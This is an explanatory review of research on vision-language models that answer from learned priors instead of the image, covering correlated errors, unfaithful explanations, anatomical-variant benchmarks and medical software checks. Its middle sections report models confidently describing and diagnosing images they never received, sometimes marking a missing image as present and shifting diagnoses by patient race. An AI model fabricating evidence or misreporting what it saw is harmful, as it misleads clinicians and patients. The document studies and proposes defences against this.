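This may help explain two results that seem to conflict. Ma and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step about unusual pictures. Among cases where the image called for a different answer, the model kept its no-image answer 48% of the time, up from 43% without the instruction, and accuracy fell from 51% to 43%. Alzahrani and colleagues gained about four points by turning on reasoning, but they used models with a built-in reasoning mode, whereas Ma and colleagues prompted a version meant to answer directly. Training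 in how to reason about pictures may explain the difference, but the two tests also used different questions, and neither study compared both kinds of model on the same ones.

### The largest models are mostly unexamined

Patching a model or reading its activations requires access to its internal values, which companies do not offer for their leading commercial models. These researchers therefore used open models, mostly with 2 to 10 billion parameters. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, who tested models with up to 72 billion, found that the larger versions of two model families followed the image more often. On recoloured objects, one family rose from 58% to 87% and the other from 75% to 96%. Lietzow and colleagues found that on questions about general knowledge, the larger Qwen model resisted the misleading picture 56% of the time, compared with 18% for the smaller one. Larger models may thus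 be better at choosing between memory and the image, but the conflicting results on counting make it risky to assume the trend continues at much larger sizes.

Researchers have also done little to test how reasoning affects reliance on memory in current commercial models. Liu and colleagues varied the length of reasoning only up to about 600 tokens, but today's models can produce many thousands before they answer.

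Ma and colleagues measured how far an image shifts a model's confidence in the right answer, but they could not make even this simple measurement for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash because it requires the probabilities behind each answer. When GPT-5.5 repeats the answer it gave without the image, even though the image contradicts it, only OpenAI can currently find out whether the model missed the relevant detail or gave it too little weight.

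## If the answer is right, does it matter whether the model used the image?

Whether the model used the image matters only when we don't already know that its answer is right. People who ask about an image usually don't know the answer, so they have to decide how far to trust the reply. That decision should take into account whether a different image would have produced a different reply.

### High accuracy can hide a complete failure

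Suppose that one part in 1,000 on a production line is defective. A system that calls every part sound without examining any of them is 99.9% accurate, but it finds none of the defects it was installed to find. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate of cancer in North American breast screening at three or four per 1,000 women screened, so a system that called every mammogram normal would be at least 99.6% accurate.

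A system that ignores the image can be more accurate than models that analyze it. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) asked four open vision-language models for each mammogram's BI-RADS category, a standard rating from 0 to 6 that doctors use to decide what to do next. In one collection, 59.4% of the mammograms had the same category, so always giving that answer would have been 59.4% accurate. The best model was 42.4% accurate.

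The usual remedy is to report two figures: the share of defective parts a system catches and the share of sound parts it passes. A system that labels every part sound scores zero on the first. This works for defects the testers thought of and collected, but it can't show whether a model would catch a defect that wasn't in the test.

Another approach is to check whether each answer depends on the image. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred only the part of each picture that the question was about and measured how much six open models' next-word probabilities changed. On three tests of perception, they barely changed for 40 to 97% of questions, depending on the model and the test. Some of these cases may be harmless, because a blurred bus can still be recognisable as a bus. Zhang argues that the blur was strong enough because a classifier given the image encoder's output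 could tell blurred pictures from clean ones 72 to 79% of the time, but blur can be detectable without hiding the answer.

Qwen3-VL-8B was not always more likely to be wrong when blurring the relevant part of the picture had little effect. On questions about whether an object was present, it got 10.5% wrong in the fifth of cases where blurring mattered least and none wrong in the fifth where it mattered most. But on a test of basic visual distinctions, it got 15% wrong where blurring mattered least and 25% wrong where it mattered most. On both tests, most of the answers that hardly depended on the relevant part of the picture were right, and an accuracy score would count them as successful perception.

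### A repeated prior can look like new evidence

Suppose a disease affects one patient in 33 (odds of 1 to 32), and a certain medical history is eight times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it. A clinician who reads that history multiplies the odds by eight and gets 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The clinician then gives the scan and the history to a VLM, which ignores the scan and answers "positive" because of the history.

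If the clinician treats this answer as separate evidence that also multiplies the odds by eight, the odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. The probability should still be 20%, because nobody has learned anything from the scan.

The factor of eight need not be an exaggeration. If the model answers "positive" for exactly those patients who have the history, a test on all patients will correctly find that its positive answers are eight times as common among the sick. But the clinician has already used that information. The relevant ratio is the one among patients with the same history:

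P(positive | disease, history) ÷ P(positive | no disease, history)

The model answers "positive" for all of these patients, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4. A model that uses both the scan and the history causes a milder version of the same problem, because only the part of its answer that comes from the scan is new.

Radiologists seem to treat AI output as independent of what they already know. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists diagnose chest X-rays with and without predictions from an image classifier. The classifier was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. The radiologists and the classifier used the same X-ray, so their opinions overlapped. The researchers compared three models of the radiologists' beliefs, and the best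 fit to their estimates was the one in which they ignored this overlap. For example, when the classifier put the probability of a finding between 20 and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, whereas someone who allowed for the overlap would have lowered them.

The radiologists also gave the AI's evidence too little weight. In the weighted form of Bayes' rule described earlier, the correct weight is one, but their weight on the AI was 0.26. At that weight, an apparent factor of eight counts as only about 1.7, so the clinician in the example would move from 20% to about 30% instead of 67%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people underweight AI predictions. Underweighting limits the damage from a model that only repeats the history, but it also wastes good advice from a model that has used the scan.

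The experiment is good evidence that experts can double-count shared information, though it differs from the example because the shared information was the X-ray rather than the history, and the AI was a classifier that gave probabilities rather than a VLM that wrote answers.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model the consequences mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They define an AI's value to a person as the improvement an ideal decision-maker would get from adding the AI's output to what the person already knows. A model that repeats the history has zero value, so a clinician who counts the history twice can at best do as well as without the model. If the AI's information partly overlaps with the person's, a weak AI can make decisions worse while a stronger one improves them. If the overlap is high, letting either the person or the AI decide alone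 is always better than having a person who double-counts use the AI as an assistant.

### The errors fall on unusual cases, and other models share them

A model that answers from memory instead of from the image is right when the case is typical, so its errors collect in unusual cases, such as a rare defect or a patient with unusual anatomy. These are also the cases where the user's own expectations are most likely to be wrong.

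Users may also be less likely to question these errors. A model that relies on how common a disease is will usually answer that a rare one is absent. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covered 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs and found that radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results but only 84% of its positive ones. The high agreement may be reasonable, since most of the negatives were probably correct, but it leaves few cases in which a radiologist would catch a wrong one.

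Asking several models helps only if they make different mistakes. If three models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they all fail on the same cases, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement gives false reassurance.

Real models' results are partly correlated. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) compared 17 vision-language models from eight families on three sets of questions about images. On the largest set, the correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families, and Bugaud estimated that the 17 models were worth about three independent voters. A weighted vote of all 17 scored 86.7%, only slightly above the best single model's 86.3%.

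An illegible sign is hard for every model, so shared priors are not the only possible cause. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* gives more direct evidence, because the six models tended to be insensitive to blurring on the same questions. The rank correlation between models averaged 0.40 (0 means no relation and 1 an identical order). The problem seems to grow with ability among language models in general. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

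Still, models differ in their priors, as Ma and colleagues showed by comparing answers given without the image. A second model from another company will catch some errors, but its agreement is much weaker confirmation than a second independent reading.

### The stated reasons may not be the ones that mattered

A user who doubts an answer can ask the model to explain it, but the explanation can mislead even when the answer is right. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) points out that models can reach correct answers through steps that misdescribe the image, and that scoring only the final answers misses these errors.

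*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tested whether explanations mention what influenced the answer. For about 5,300 test questions, the researchers used an image editor to remove one object from the picture, then measured how much the answer probabilities of eight open models changed. If removing a backpack changes the answer a lot, a faithful explanation should mention the backpack. But some explanations left out an object whose removal had a large effect, and some mentioned one whose removal hardly mattered. Explanations written after the answer matched these effects better than reasoning written before it. A manual check found the automated edits and their descriptions correct in 88% of cases.

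Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found a similar gap when they studied cues that bias a model's answer. Models rarely mentioned subtle cues in the image and more often mentioned explicit cues in the text.

The mammography tests show that a reader can conclude little from an explanation that sounds reasonable. For one mammogram, the correct category was 0, which means that the patient needs more imaging. InternVL3 gave category 0 but described the breast as normal, which would make it category 1. MedGemma also described the breast as normal and gave category 1, which matches that description. InternVL3's answer counts as correct even though it contradicts the model's own description. In most cases, the explanation and the answer supported the same wrong category. The models' stated confidence also did not fall when Nam and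 colleagues replaced the mammogram with an unrelated photograph or a blank image, or left it out.

Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly influenced an answer, have similar problems. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) checked whether the coloured areas matched the places radiologists had marked, and whether covering the coloured areas changed the answer. Every medical VLM in the study failed at least one of its three tests, while classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays passed all three.

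Explanations can still be useful to someone who has the image. If a model says that a dog has four legs and the reader counts five, the reader can tell that the model is wrong. But comparing the explanation with the image tests whether the description is true, not whether the model used the image, and a reader who has to check every detail saves little work.

### The case for using priors

Ignoring priors would often be worse. Suppose that three women in every 1,000 screened have cancer, and that a faint shadow on a mammogram is 20 times as likely if cancer is present. A reader who considered only the shadow would put the probability of cancer at 95%. Including the prior lowers it to about 6%. A 6% probability may justify another scan, but not telling the patient she has cancer.

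Radiologists routinely combine images with other information. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy area on a chest X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is more likely if the patient has a persistent cough, and cancer if the patient has no cough. In their experiment, clinical history reduced radiologists' average error by 4%, whereas the AI's predictions did not help.

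Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, reviewed 20 studies and found that clinical information mostly made reports more accurate. The largest gain came from a small experiment by Doubilet and Herman, in which the share of abnormalities found on chest X-rays rose from 38% to 84% when the patient's history suggested them. But the history had also suggested all nine false findings. In another study, three of five scan reports became less accurate when the clinical information was wrong. Most of these experiments were small, and the reviewers rated their quality as moderate.

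It also matters when the reader receives the history. Berbaum and colleagues had nine readers examine children's X-rays and measured their accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The readers scored 0.675 without the history, 0.693 when they received it after viewing the image and 0.745 when they received it before. This suggests that a history helps mainly by guiding where and how readers look. A model that uses the history instead of the image misses most of that benefit.

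People also make errors because of what they expect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, so that only about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. The two settings differed in other ways, but laboratory experiments with non-experts show the same effect. In one experiment, described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared half the time and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time.

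Evans and colleagues call this tendency "probably adaptive" in most of life, because reports of very rare things are usually mistaken. Expert readers have expectations too, so it would be unfair to demand that a VLM have none. An answer based on prior knowledge can also be useful to someone who lacks that knowledge. A person who doesn't know how many legs a spider has learns something from the answer "eight", even if the model never counted the legs in the image.

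### When relying on a prior is sound

These arguments support using priors together with the image, but not giving the same answer whatever the image shows. Relying on a prior is sound if clear visual evidence can overturn it.

In the earlier dog example, a model that weighs the image correctly answers "five" once the evidence for five legs outweighs the prior of 999 to 1. A model that gives the image half that weight needs evidence of about a million to one (999 squared), and one that gives it no weight never changes its answer. All three are right about an ordinary dog, so testing them on ordinary dogs cannot show which one weighs the image correctly.

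The radiologists in the screening study largely met this condition. Although only about one case in 100 had cancer, they found 70% of the added cancers, many of which were hard to see. Current VLMs often fail to meet it even when the evidence is much clearer. Ma and colleagues collected pictures of rare but possible scenes, including real photographs, and had reviewers confirm that each one clearly supported a single answer. When the picture contradicted the answer a model had given without it, the weakest of the 24 models, which has half a billion parameters, kept its original answer 72% of the time. Some of those errors may have occurred because the model couldn't make out the picture at all. That explanation is less likely for GPT-5.5, which had the lowest rate, 26%.

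## What happens when the image never reaches the model?

When an image never arrives, the model should report that it is missing. Often the model describes a picture anyway, and the person who asked has no sign that anything went wrong. Asadi and colleagues call this response a mirage.

### How images go missing

Sometimes the user forgets to attach the picture, or the upload fails. Images can also go missing inside medical software. A hospital's program might fetch a scan from an archive, add it to the patient's notes and send both to an *agent*, a model that works through a task in several steps and may pass parts of it to other models. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) lists three ways this can fail: the archive doesn't return the scan, the software links to the patient's record without it, or an agent passes on only a description of the patient. The request that reaches the model may still mention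 a chest X-ray.

Vohra's follow-up paper, "Absent-Byte Diagnoses", gives examples from public software in which a faulty revision lost images or task text being passed between programs or agents. According to Distractify's profile *Siddharth Vohra*, these examples show that the fault is possible but not how often it occurs in working medical systems.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared ten models on hospital cases, some of which included hundreds of images. Anthropic's Claude models returned a diagnosis in only about 65% of cases, mainly because Anthropic's interface accepted at most 100 images per request. Cases with MRI and CT scans were affected most. OpenAI's and xAI's models returned a diagnosis in about 96% of cases, and Google's in over 99%. Staff can at least see when a diagnosis is missing. If a programmer got round the limit by sending only the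 first 100 images, the model might give a confident report on a scan it had only partly received.

### Confident descriptions of missing pictures

To measure how often models describe pictures they don't have, Asadi and colleagues assembled 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories that included chest X-rays, birds, number plates and circuit diagrams. They sent each question, with no image or other instructions, to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time.

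The descriptions were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, "BYR 3342", and a crowd of 98 people. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

GPT-5 also judged the replies, counting each one as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any doubt. Under this rule, a reply that hedges doesn't count as a mirage even if it goes on to describe the image, but a confident general answer that describes no image does.

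Most models' rates rose to between 90 and 100% when the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. Developers use such instructions to make models attend to the image, but here the instruction seems to have made the models more likely to answer as if they had received one.

The companies' own chat apps produced fewer mirages than their APIs, the interfaces through which other software uses the same models. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the apps have extra safeguards. But when the researchers added "Number of attachments: 1" to the question, the apps performed about as badly as the APIs. A ChatGPT user who forgets to attach a photo may therefore get a sensible reply, while a hospital program that uses the same model and automatically adds a line about attachments may not.

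### Invented diagnoses lean towards urgent disease

In a second experiment, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image and give a final diagnosis. The prompt listed one attachment, but no image was attached. They ran the prompt 200 times for each of five kinds of image: a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, a skin mole, a pathology slide and an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity.

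"Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single results, but diseases combined outnumbered them. Many of the diseases were urgent, including melanoma, other cancers and ST-elevation myocardial infarction, a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment. A plausible reason is that the medical images people publish and discuss tend to show disease, so a model that has learned from them tends to report disease too.

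These false alarms could frighten patients and send them for tests they don't need. An invented normal result may be worse. In the 200-question test, GPT-5 responded to a missing chest X-ray with a radiology report describing clear lungs and no acute abnormality. A patient whose real X-ray showed pneumonia would have received the same reassuring report.

### One word about the patient can change the diagnosis

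In *Hearsay*, Vohra studied what determines the diagnosis a model invents when it receives no image. He used nearly the same prompt, again with the false line about an attachment, and added a short description such as "I am a 65-year-old white man". The descriptions combined two ages (32 and 65), two sexes and three words for race (white, Black and brown), and a thirteenth version of the prompt had no description. He sent each version 100 times to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for each of three missing images (a chest X-ray, a brain MRI and a skin mole), for a total of 11,700 calls.

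Sapio (2026) reports in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* that the models invented a diagnosis in 18% of the calls and declined in the rest. GPT-5.4 invented most of these diagnoses and named a disease in about half of the calls that described the patient. Claude declined every time for 30 of the 36 combinations of patient and image, and Gemini almost never invented anything.

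For a 32-year-old white man's chest X-ray, GPT-5.4 most often answered pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung (54 of 100 calls). When Vohra changed "white" to "Black", it most often answered sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs (77 of 100). For a mole on a 65-year-old man, the most common answer changed from melanoma for a white patient (40 calls) to seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, for a Black patient (58 calls).

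The patient's race also affected whether Claude answered. It always declined to diagnose the 32-year-old white man's X-ray but named sarcoidosis for the Black man in 43 calls. In one reply, it wrote that it suspected the disease "based on demographics and classic pattern".

Models' answers vary with wording, so Vohra checked whether rephrasing alone could explain the shifts. He used the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares how often each answer occurs in two sets of replies. It is 0 if the frequencies match and 1 if the sets have no answer in common. Adding the description of a young Black patient to GPT-5.4's X-ray prompt produced a divergence of 0.59, while rephrasing the prompt without changing the patient produced at most 0.04.

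The shifts could come from bias in the training data or from accurate knowledge of who gets which disease, and Vohra acknowledges that his experiment cannot separate the two. Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis in Black Americans. The 77 calls are not a probability of 77%, because a model that always names the likeliest disease would name it in all 100 calls, even if it were only slightly more likely than the next. But knowing who tends to get a disease doesn't justify giving a diagnosis. Sapio cites an estimate of fewer than 200,000 current cases of sarcoidosis in the United States, which is under one person in 1,000, so even in a group with several times the usual rate, nearly everyone is free of the disease.

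### A warning in one place and a diagnosis in another

Hospital software usually needs answers in a fixed form, so Vohra required each reply to have separate fields for the diagnosis, the model's reasoning and whether an image was present. The model could leave the diagnosis empty.

For the 65-year-old white man's mole, Claude filled in a diagnosis in 94 of 100 replies, nearly always melanoma. In 62 of those 94, Claude wrote in its reasoning that there was no image. A doctor reading the whole reply would see this warning, but a program that copied only the diagnosis field into the patient's record would leave it out. Checking the field for whether an image was present would not help either, because Claude marked it "true" in all 100 replies.

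Small changes in vocabulary can hide the problem from testers. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion" in prompts about a 65-year-old brown woman, Claude stopped diagnosing her. GPT-5.4's most common answer, seborrheic keratosis, barely changed in frequency, appearing in 62 calls with "mole" and 65 with "lesion". A hospital that tested Claude only with "lesion" would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

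Challenging a model does not reveal whether it invented its answer. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) gave a model 60 medical questions from an Italian state examination, with either the real image or a blank one. The model noted the blank image on 35 questions but declined to answer only four to six of them. Answers based on a real image were no firmer when challenged. Vague doubt overturned 62.5% of them, compared with 51.8% of the answers given with a blank image, and a made-up consensus for another answer overturned nearly all of both.

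### Telling the model that there is no image

"Absent-Byte Diagnoses" compares how models respond to false and accurate statements about whether an image is attached. Distractify reports that Vohra sent five models a total of 3,000 requests that falsely claimed to include a medical image. The models filled in the diagnosis field 617 times (20.6%). In 114 of those replies, another field stated that a diagnosis was impossible. When Vohra told the models that there was no image, they gave no diagnosis in any of 19,350 calls.

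The contrast shows that these models can decline, and do so very reliably when the text is accurate about whether an image is attached. The profile's conclusion that the fault lies in the mismatch and not in the models is too generous to them. In the 200-question test, Asadi and colleagues said nothing about attachments, and asking about "this chest X-ray" was often enough to produce a mirage. A model also has some means of detecting a missing image, since the request contains no image tokens, but in these experiments the models often gave more weight to what the text implied.

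The follow-up also repeats the comparison of the white and Black 32-year-old men with the same figures, 54 and 77. It probably uses the same calls, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

### What OpenAI found in its own models

OpenAI has published a much lower rate for GPT-5, one of the models that Asadi and colleagues tested. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. The older model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5, according to *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), the Chinese version of OpenAI's launch announcement.

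OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this situation by removing essential material, such as an image, from users' requests and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. The low rate shows that such training can work, but the test closely resembles the training, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model handles requests that look different.

Later models did worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 answered questions about missing charts 34% of the time, whether the prompt was strict about the form of the answer ("Only output an integer") or flexible. GPT-5.2 answered 54% of the time with flexible prompts and 88.8% with strict ones. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 prioritized following the format over declining to answer. That can only be part of the reason, because GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 with flexible prompts too. The increase from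 GPT-5's 9% is harder to interpret because OpenAI didn't separate strict and flexible prompts in that earlier result.

A model can become more honest overall and still get worse at handling a missing image. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.1 was deceptive in 7.7% of real conversations and GPT-5.2 in 1.6%. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) also reports that GPT-5.4, which invented most of the diagnoses in *Hearsay*, was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for context in health conversations when information might be missing.

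### Why the rates disagree

The tests differ in what they told the model and in what they counted as a failure.

| Test | What the prompt implied | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asadi and colleagues, 200 questions | There was an image | No mention of a missing image and no doubt | Over 60% on average |
| Vohra, *Hearsay* | One image was attached | A diagnosis in the diagnosis field | 18% |
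| "Absent-Byte Diagnoses", as Distractify reports it | An image was attached | A diagnosis in the diagnosis field | 20.6% |
| The same study's control calls | No image was attached | A diagnosis in the diagnosis field | 0% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | There was a chart | A response classed as deceptive | 9% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | There was a chart | A response classed as deceptive | 54% or 88.8%, depending on the format |

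The scoring method alone can greatly change the failure rate. Of Vohra's 100 Claude replies about the white man's mole, 94% fail if every filled-in diagnosis counts as a failure, but 32% fail if a reply counts only when its reasoning doesn't acknowledge the missing image. The first method suits a program that reads only the diagnosis, and the second suits a person who reads the explanation.

The form a model has to fill in may also affect how often it invents a disease. Gemini 3 Pro often invented diseases in the 200-run test, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, almost never did in *Hearsay*, even though the prompts were nearly identical. Google may have improved the model. But Vohra's form also asked whether an image was present and allowed the diagnosis to be left blank, which may have prompted the model to check.

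Reasoning settings differ too. OpenAI's figures cover versions that reason before answering, whereas Asadi and colleagues averaged over models set to various levels of reasoning, including none. In *Hearsay*, Claude ran without reasoning because Anthropic's interface turned it off when Vohra required the fixed form. OpenAI's 9% therefore does not contradict the average of over 60%. A hospital needs the rate for its own model, prompts and answer format, which it can measure by removing the images from a sample of its requests.

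### Checking that the image arrived

Unlike most of the errors in earlier sections, this one can be fixed without a better model, because the software that sends the request can check whether it contains an image.

Asking the model to check whether an image arrived is unreliable. Among other remedies, Vohra's *Hearsay* suggests a rule that empties the diagnosis field whenever the model reports that no image is present. The rule would have blocked nothing in the paper's own data, because across all 11,700 replies, whenever the models invented a diagnosis, they also reported an image.

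"Absent-Byte Diagnoses" therefore assigns this check to the calling software, which keeps its own record of the task and the images that belong to it. Just before sending the request, the software compares it with that record. When the reply comes back, the software checks again that the task and images match before it releases the diagnosis to any other program. If an image has disappeared or the task has changed, the software stops the process so that nobody receives a finding made without the image.

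Distractify reports a test of this design on 6,165 simulated requests, of which 1,118 were valid and 5,047 contained a fault. Three versions of the software passed every valid request and blocked every faulty one. This shows that programmers can implement the rule correctly, but real systems may lose images in ways the test did not cover.

Many of the false statements in these experiments imitate a line that software adds automatically, such as "number of image attachments: 1". A simpler measure that would also help is for the software to count the images in the request and report that number. If an image were missing, the model would then be told so plainly, and the models gave no diagnosis in 19,350 calls with such a statement. The software has to count at the last step before the model, because an image can still be lost after an earlier count.

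Neither measure can detect a file that arrives intact but shows nothing useful, such as a blank scan, or a model that receives the right image but doesn't use it. Detecting the second problem requires another check, such as comparing the model's answers with and without the image.

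## What goes wrong when a patient's anatomy is unusual?

Most of the tests described so far used pictures that researchers had generated or edited, because real examples, such as dogs with five legs, are very hard to find. Hospitals, however, have real X-rays and scans of people born with six fingers on a hand or with their heart on the right. The unusual feature is visible in these unaltered images and the textbook answer is wrong, so they are a natural test of whether a VLM reads a scan or reports what scans normally show.

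### Three anatomical variants

*Polydactyly*, having extra fingers or toes, occurs in about one in 800 to 2,700 births. A *horseshoe kidney*, in which the two kidneys are joined at their lower ends, occurs in about one person in 500. In *situs inversus*, the organs of the chest and abdomen are mirrored, so the heart points to the right and the liver is on the left. The usual estimate is one person in 10,000, though the case report *Situs Inversus Totalis* gives a range of one in 8,000 to 25,000.

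A busy hospital will see rare variants regularly. If it scans 50,000 abdomens a year, it should expect about 100 horseshoe kidneys. A model could miss all of them with little change in its overall accuracy, as with rare defects and cancers.

### AdversarialAnatomyBench

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdversarialAnatomyBench, a collection of 100 images of unusual anatomy matched with 100 of usual anatomy. The researchers first released it in December 2025 and have since updated the study, which now covers 25 models.

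The images show 20 body parts and come from seven kinds of imaging: X-ray, CT, MRI, magnetic resonance angiography (which shows blood vessels), ultrasound, fluoroscopy (X-ray video) and photography. The 34 questions have short answers that are easy to check, such as how many fingers a hand has or which side the tip of the heart is on. The questions are the same for usual and unusual anatomy, so a model that ignored the images and gave the textbook answer would get every usual case right and every unusual one wrong.

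On average, the models were right on 71% of the usual images and 28% of the unusual ones. Three medical students with little radiology experience answered the same questions and averaged 91.2% and 83.0%.

| | Correct, usual anatomy | Correct, unusual anatomy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
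| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 25.0% | 71.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | 69.9% | 33.0% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 37.0% | 41.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best model on usual anatomy and nearly matched the students, but it was right on only a quarter of the unusual images. GPT-5 was the best model on unusual anatomy, but it still scored little more than half as well as the students.

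Poor image quality does not explain the gap. The two sets of images were of similar quality, and the gap remained when the researchers reduced the resolution and contrast of both. It also remained when they ran three of the models five times.

The collection is small, though. GPT-5 got every image wrong for 16 of the 34 variants, but 15 of the variants have only one image, so some of those results may rest on a single answer. Thirty of the 100 unusual images are paired with questions about ventilated lungs or about fingers or toes. When Mayer and colleagues gave every variant equal weight, GPT-5's gap between usual and unusual anatomy widened from 36 to 46 points. The students' scores show that someone with a few years of medical training can see most of the variants, but they don't show how well radiologists would do.

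### The errors follow the textbook

When two kidneys had fused into one, the models reported two separate kidneys in 96% of cases. They reported five fingers in 74% of cases of polydactyly, in which a hand has extra fingers. They reported two ureters, the tubes that carry urine from the kidneys to the bladder, in 84% of cases where the patient had an extra one.

Across all 25 models, about 82% of the errors on unusual images matched the usual answer. Some of these matches were unavoidable, because when a question has only two possible answers, such as left or right, the only wrong answer for an unusual image is the usual one. The counting questions don't have this problem, because a count can be wrong in many ways. They make up 23 of the 34 questions, and the kidney, finger and ureter results all come from them.

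When the students made mistakes, they also tended to give the usual answer. They did so on 11.7% of the unusual images and gave some other wrong answer on about 5%. Expectations mislead people too, but the students could usually set them aside when the image showed something else.

Mayer and colleagues asked two of the models to draw a box around each item to be counted, to test whether they were locating the structures correctly and then reporting the wrong number. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the right number of boxes for 84% of the usual images and 10% of the unusual ones. Qwen3-VL 235B did so for 58% and 18%. These results make it less likely that the models find all six fingers and then answer "five" because of a prior. A prior learned from text could still affect the number of boxes, though, because a VLM writes their coordinates as text.

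### Medical training helped with usual anatomy

Google's MedGemma 4B has the same architecture as its general model, Gemma 3 4B, but has had medical training. It was right on 70% of the usual images, compared with 44% for the general model. On the unusual images, it scored 33%, slightly below the general model's 37%. Medical training may have mainly taught the model what anatomy normally looks like. The three other medical models in the study scored between 11% and 26% on unusual anatomy.

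Larger models also did little better on unusual anatomy. Between the smallest and largest of five Qwen3-VL models, accuracy rose from 71% to 78% on usual anatomy, but only from 25.0% to 25.9% on unusual anatomy. Neither longer reasoning nor warnings about rare anatomy closed the gap.

### Models call nearly everything unusual

Mayer and colleagues asked ten models whether they could see anything atypical in each image and, if so, what. Most models flagged most images, including most of those showing usual anatomy. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 99 of the 100 unusual images, but it identified the relevant variant in only about a third of them, and no other model did better. Some of the "usual" images may contain other abnormalities, so not every extra flag was a mistake. Still, a warning that appears on nearly every scan doesn't help a doctor decide which ones to look at again.

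The researchers also asked two-choice questions about what to do next, using 70 of the images. In one question, the model is given a pregnancy ultrasound and told that one neonatal resuscitation team has been called to the delivery. It must decide whether one team is enough, and the answer is no if the scan shows twins or triplets.

This time the models did better on unusual anatomy. GPT-5 was right on 89% of the unusual images and 23% of the usual ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 80% and 43%, and Llama 4 Maverick on 77% and 20%. They did better because they tended to choose the more cautious option, which was correct when the anatomy was unusual and wrong when it was not, and not because they had become better at recognising variants. A model that always chose the cautious option would be right half the time overall, and these three were right between 49% and 61% of the time.

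If the test had included only rare cases, GPT-5 would have looked quite safe. Needless caution can also harm patients. In another question, the cautious option was genetic counselling and possible amniocentesis, which carries a small risk of miscarriage. Mayer and colleagues regard these results as preliminary because there were few questions and the answers depended heavily on wording.

### Separating knowledge of anatomy from reading the scan

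When a model answers that the liver is to the right of the stomach, the answer may come from the scan or from anatomy learned in training. To separate the two, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Your other Left!*, used a dataset of abdominal CT slices, each randomly rotated or flipped, called MIRP (Medical Imaging Relative Positioning). A flipped slice looks much like a scan of someone with situs inversus.

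For each slice, the researchers used organ-outlining software to locate two structures, then asked the models yes-or-no questions about whether one was above, below, to the left of or to the right of the other. Half of the correct answers were "yes". The researchers told the models to rely on the image rather than on knowledge of anatomy. All four models (GPT-4o, Pixtral, Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro) were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

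Wolf and colleagues then rescored the left-or-right answers against the positions of organs in a normal body. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51% to 76%. Pixtral's rose from 51% to 57% and Llama 3.2's from 49% to 55%, while Janus Pro's stayed at 49%. Because the slices had been flipped at random, GPT-4o could not have got those answers from the images, so it must have used prior knowledge of anatomy.

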